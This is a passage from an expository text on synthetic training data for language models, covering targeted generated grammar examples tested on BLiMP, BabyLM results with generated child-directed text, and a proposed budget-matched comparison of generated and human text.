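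### Rare constructions in a small corpus

A corpus can also be large enough overall but contain too few examples of a particular kind. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, examined this problem in grammar. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 100 million tokens of web text, roughly as much language as a 13-year-old has encountered, and tested it on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs. The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50%.

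They picked the nine constructions on which the model did worst. For each one, they trained a new model after replacing 1% of the web text with generated documents, each containing a sentence with that construction. They varied the genre and vocabulary to keep the documents diverse. The million generated tokens contained only about 3,000 sentences of the required kind. As a control, another model trained on 1% of generated text that didn't target any construction. The sentences below are invented examples of each type:

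| Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Web text only | 1% untargeted | 1% targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cooks who Ann likes ever smile. | The cooks who only Ann likes ever smile. | 20.9 | 17.0 | 69.4 |
| Every guest is there complaining. | There is every guest complaining. | 23.4 | 12.6 | 51.8 |
| Ann knew what the boy who left had bought. | Ann knew that the boy who left had bought. | 23.8 | 24.6 | 41.2 |
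| Will Ann ever sing? | Ann will ever sing. | 30.8 | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| It is herself that Ann admired. | It is herself that admired Ann. | 37.2 | 44.7 | 78.9 |
| Who did Ann's praising Tom annoy? | Who did Ann's praising annoy Tom? | 40.4 | 31.3 | 52.2 |
| Ann will buy what hat? | What will Ann buy hat? | 45.3 | 44.6 | 63.2 |
| What hats will Ann buy and Tom wear? | What will Ann buy hats and Tom wear? | 46.5 | 40.7 | 62.4 |
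| The girls who like Tom hurt themselves. | The girls who like Tom hurt himself. | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.0 |

Eight of the nine scores rose, but only four ended clearly above 50%. The smaller gains, of 12 or 13 points, could be partly chance, because untargeted text alone lowered two scores by about 10 points.

The large gains are harder to dismiss. On the "herself" sentences, the small model scored 78.9%, while Llama 3 70B, which had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%. As few as about 30 example sentences, 0.01% of the training text, raised the score from 37.2% to 72.3%. Average scores over all of BLiMP generally stayed level or rose slightly.

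More examples didn't always help. On the last construction, the model scored below 50% with every number of examples tested. Renduchintala and Bhatia suspect that a nearby noun, such as "Tom" in the example, misleads the model. They described each test pattern to the generator, and BLiMP's sentences come from templates, so the results don't show how well the models would handle these constructions in ordinary human writing.

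Text generated without a specific target has worked less well at this scale. In the BabyLM competition, researchers train models on about as many words as a child encounters. *Qwenfant* (2026) describes a 2024 entry that used generated bedtime stories and a 2025 entry that used generated examples of how adults talk to children (child-directed speech). Both teams found that this text made overall performance worse. Other entries generated text during training, with limited success.

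These results are consistent with TinyStories, whose student models only had to write stories like the ones they had read. BabyLM models face broader tests, and simple stories probably add little that a small collection of human text doesn't already contain. The grammar documents, by contrast, supplied material that the corpus had very little of.

### A test for substitution

The natural way to find out whether generated text can replace human text is to train on the generated text and test on real text. But a good score shows only that the text is useful. To show that generating it was the best use of a budget, a developer also has to try spending the same effort on human text:

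1. Set aside real text for testing, such as stories by native speakers or genuine clinical notes, and keep it away from the generator.
2. Fix a budget in money or in hours of work.
3. Spend it on generated text, including the cost of checking, and train a student.
4. Spend the same amount on collecting human text, and train an identical student.
5. Test both, along with a student that had neither.

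If the three students score $S_{\text{gen}}$, $S_{\text{human}}$ and $S_0$, the share of the human text's benefit that generated text provides is

$$\frac{S_{\text{gen}}-S_0}{S_{\text{human}}-S_0}$$

For Velasco and Roque's largest Indonesian student models, translated text provided 86% of the benefit of native pretraining for sentiment, 126% for inference and 31% for toxicity. A developer who tested only sentiment and inference would have concluded that native text was unnecessary. None of the experiments above, including this one, compared generated and human text at equal effort.

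In Javanese and Sundanese, it would have been affordable to train a student model on human stories and compare the results with training on GPT-4o's. Pranida and colleagues paid four people for about eight days' work each, a total of 5 million rupiah, or less than two months' minimum wage in Indonesia. They got 1,124 usable human stories and corrections to 1,000 translated ones. They used all of them for testing, rather than setting aside some of the human stories for training.

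Whether generated examples are a better buy than human ones depends on how many of them it takes to match one human example. Ashok and May's estimates work out at about 1.2 for one dataset and more than 85 for another. Generated examples would therefore have to cost only slightly less than human ones on the first dataset, but less than 1/85 as much on the second.

Generating text usually takes few enough resources to meet even the stricter condition, but checking it may take too many. Sinanta and colleagues needed two speakers of each language to rate 810 texts apiece, because an AI judge was unreliable. In a language with few available speakers, the people checking generated sentences could have spent that time writing or recording real ones.
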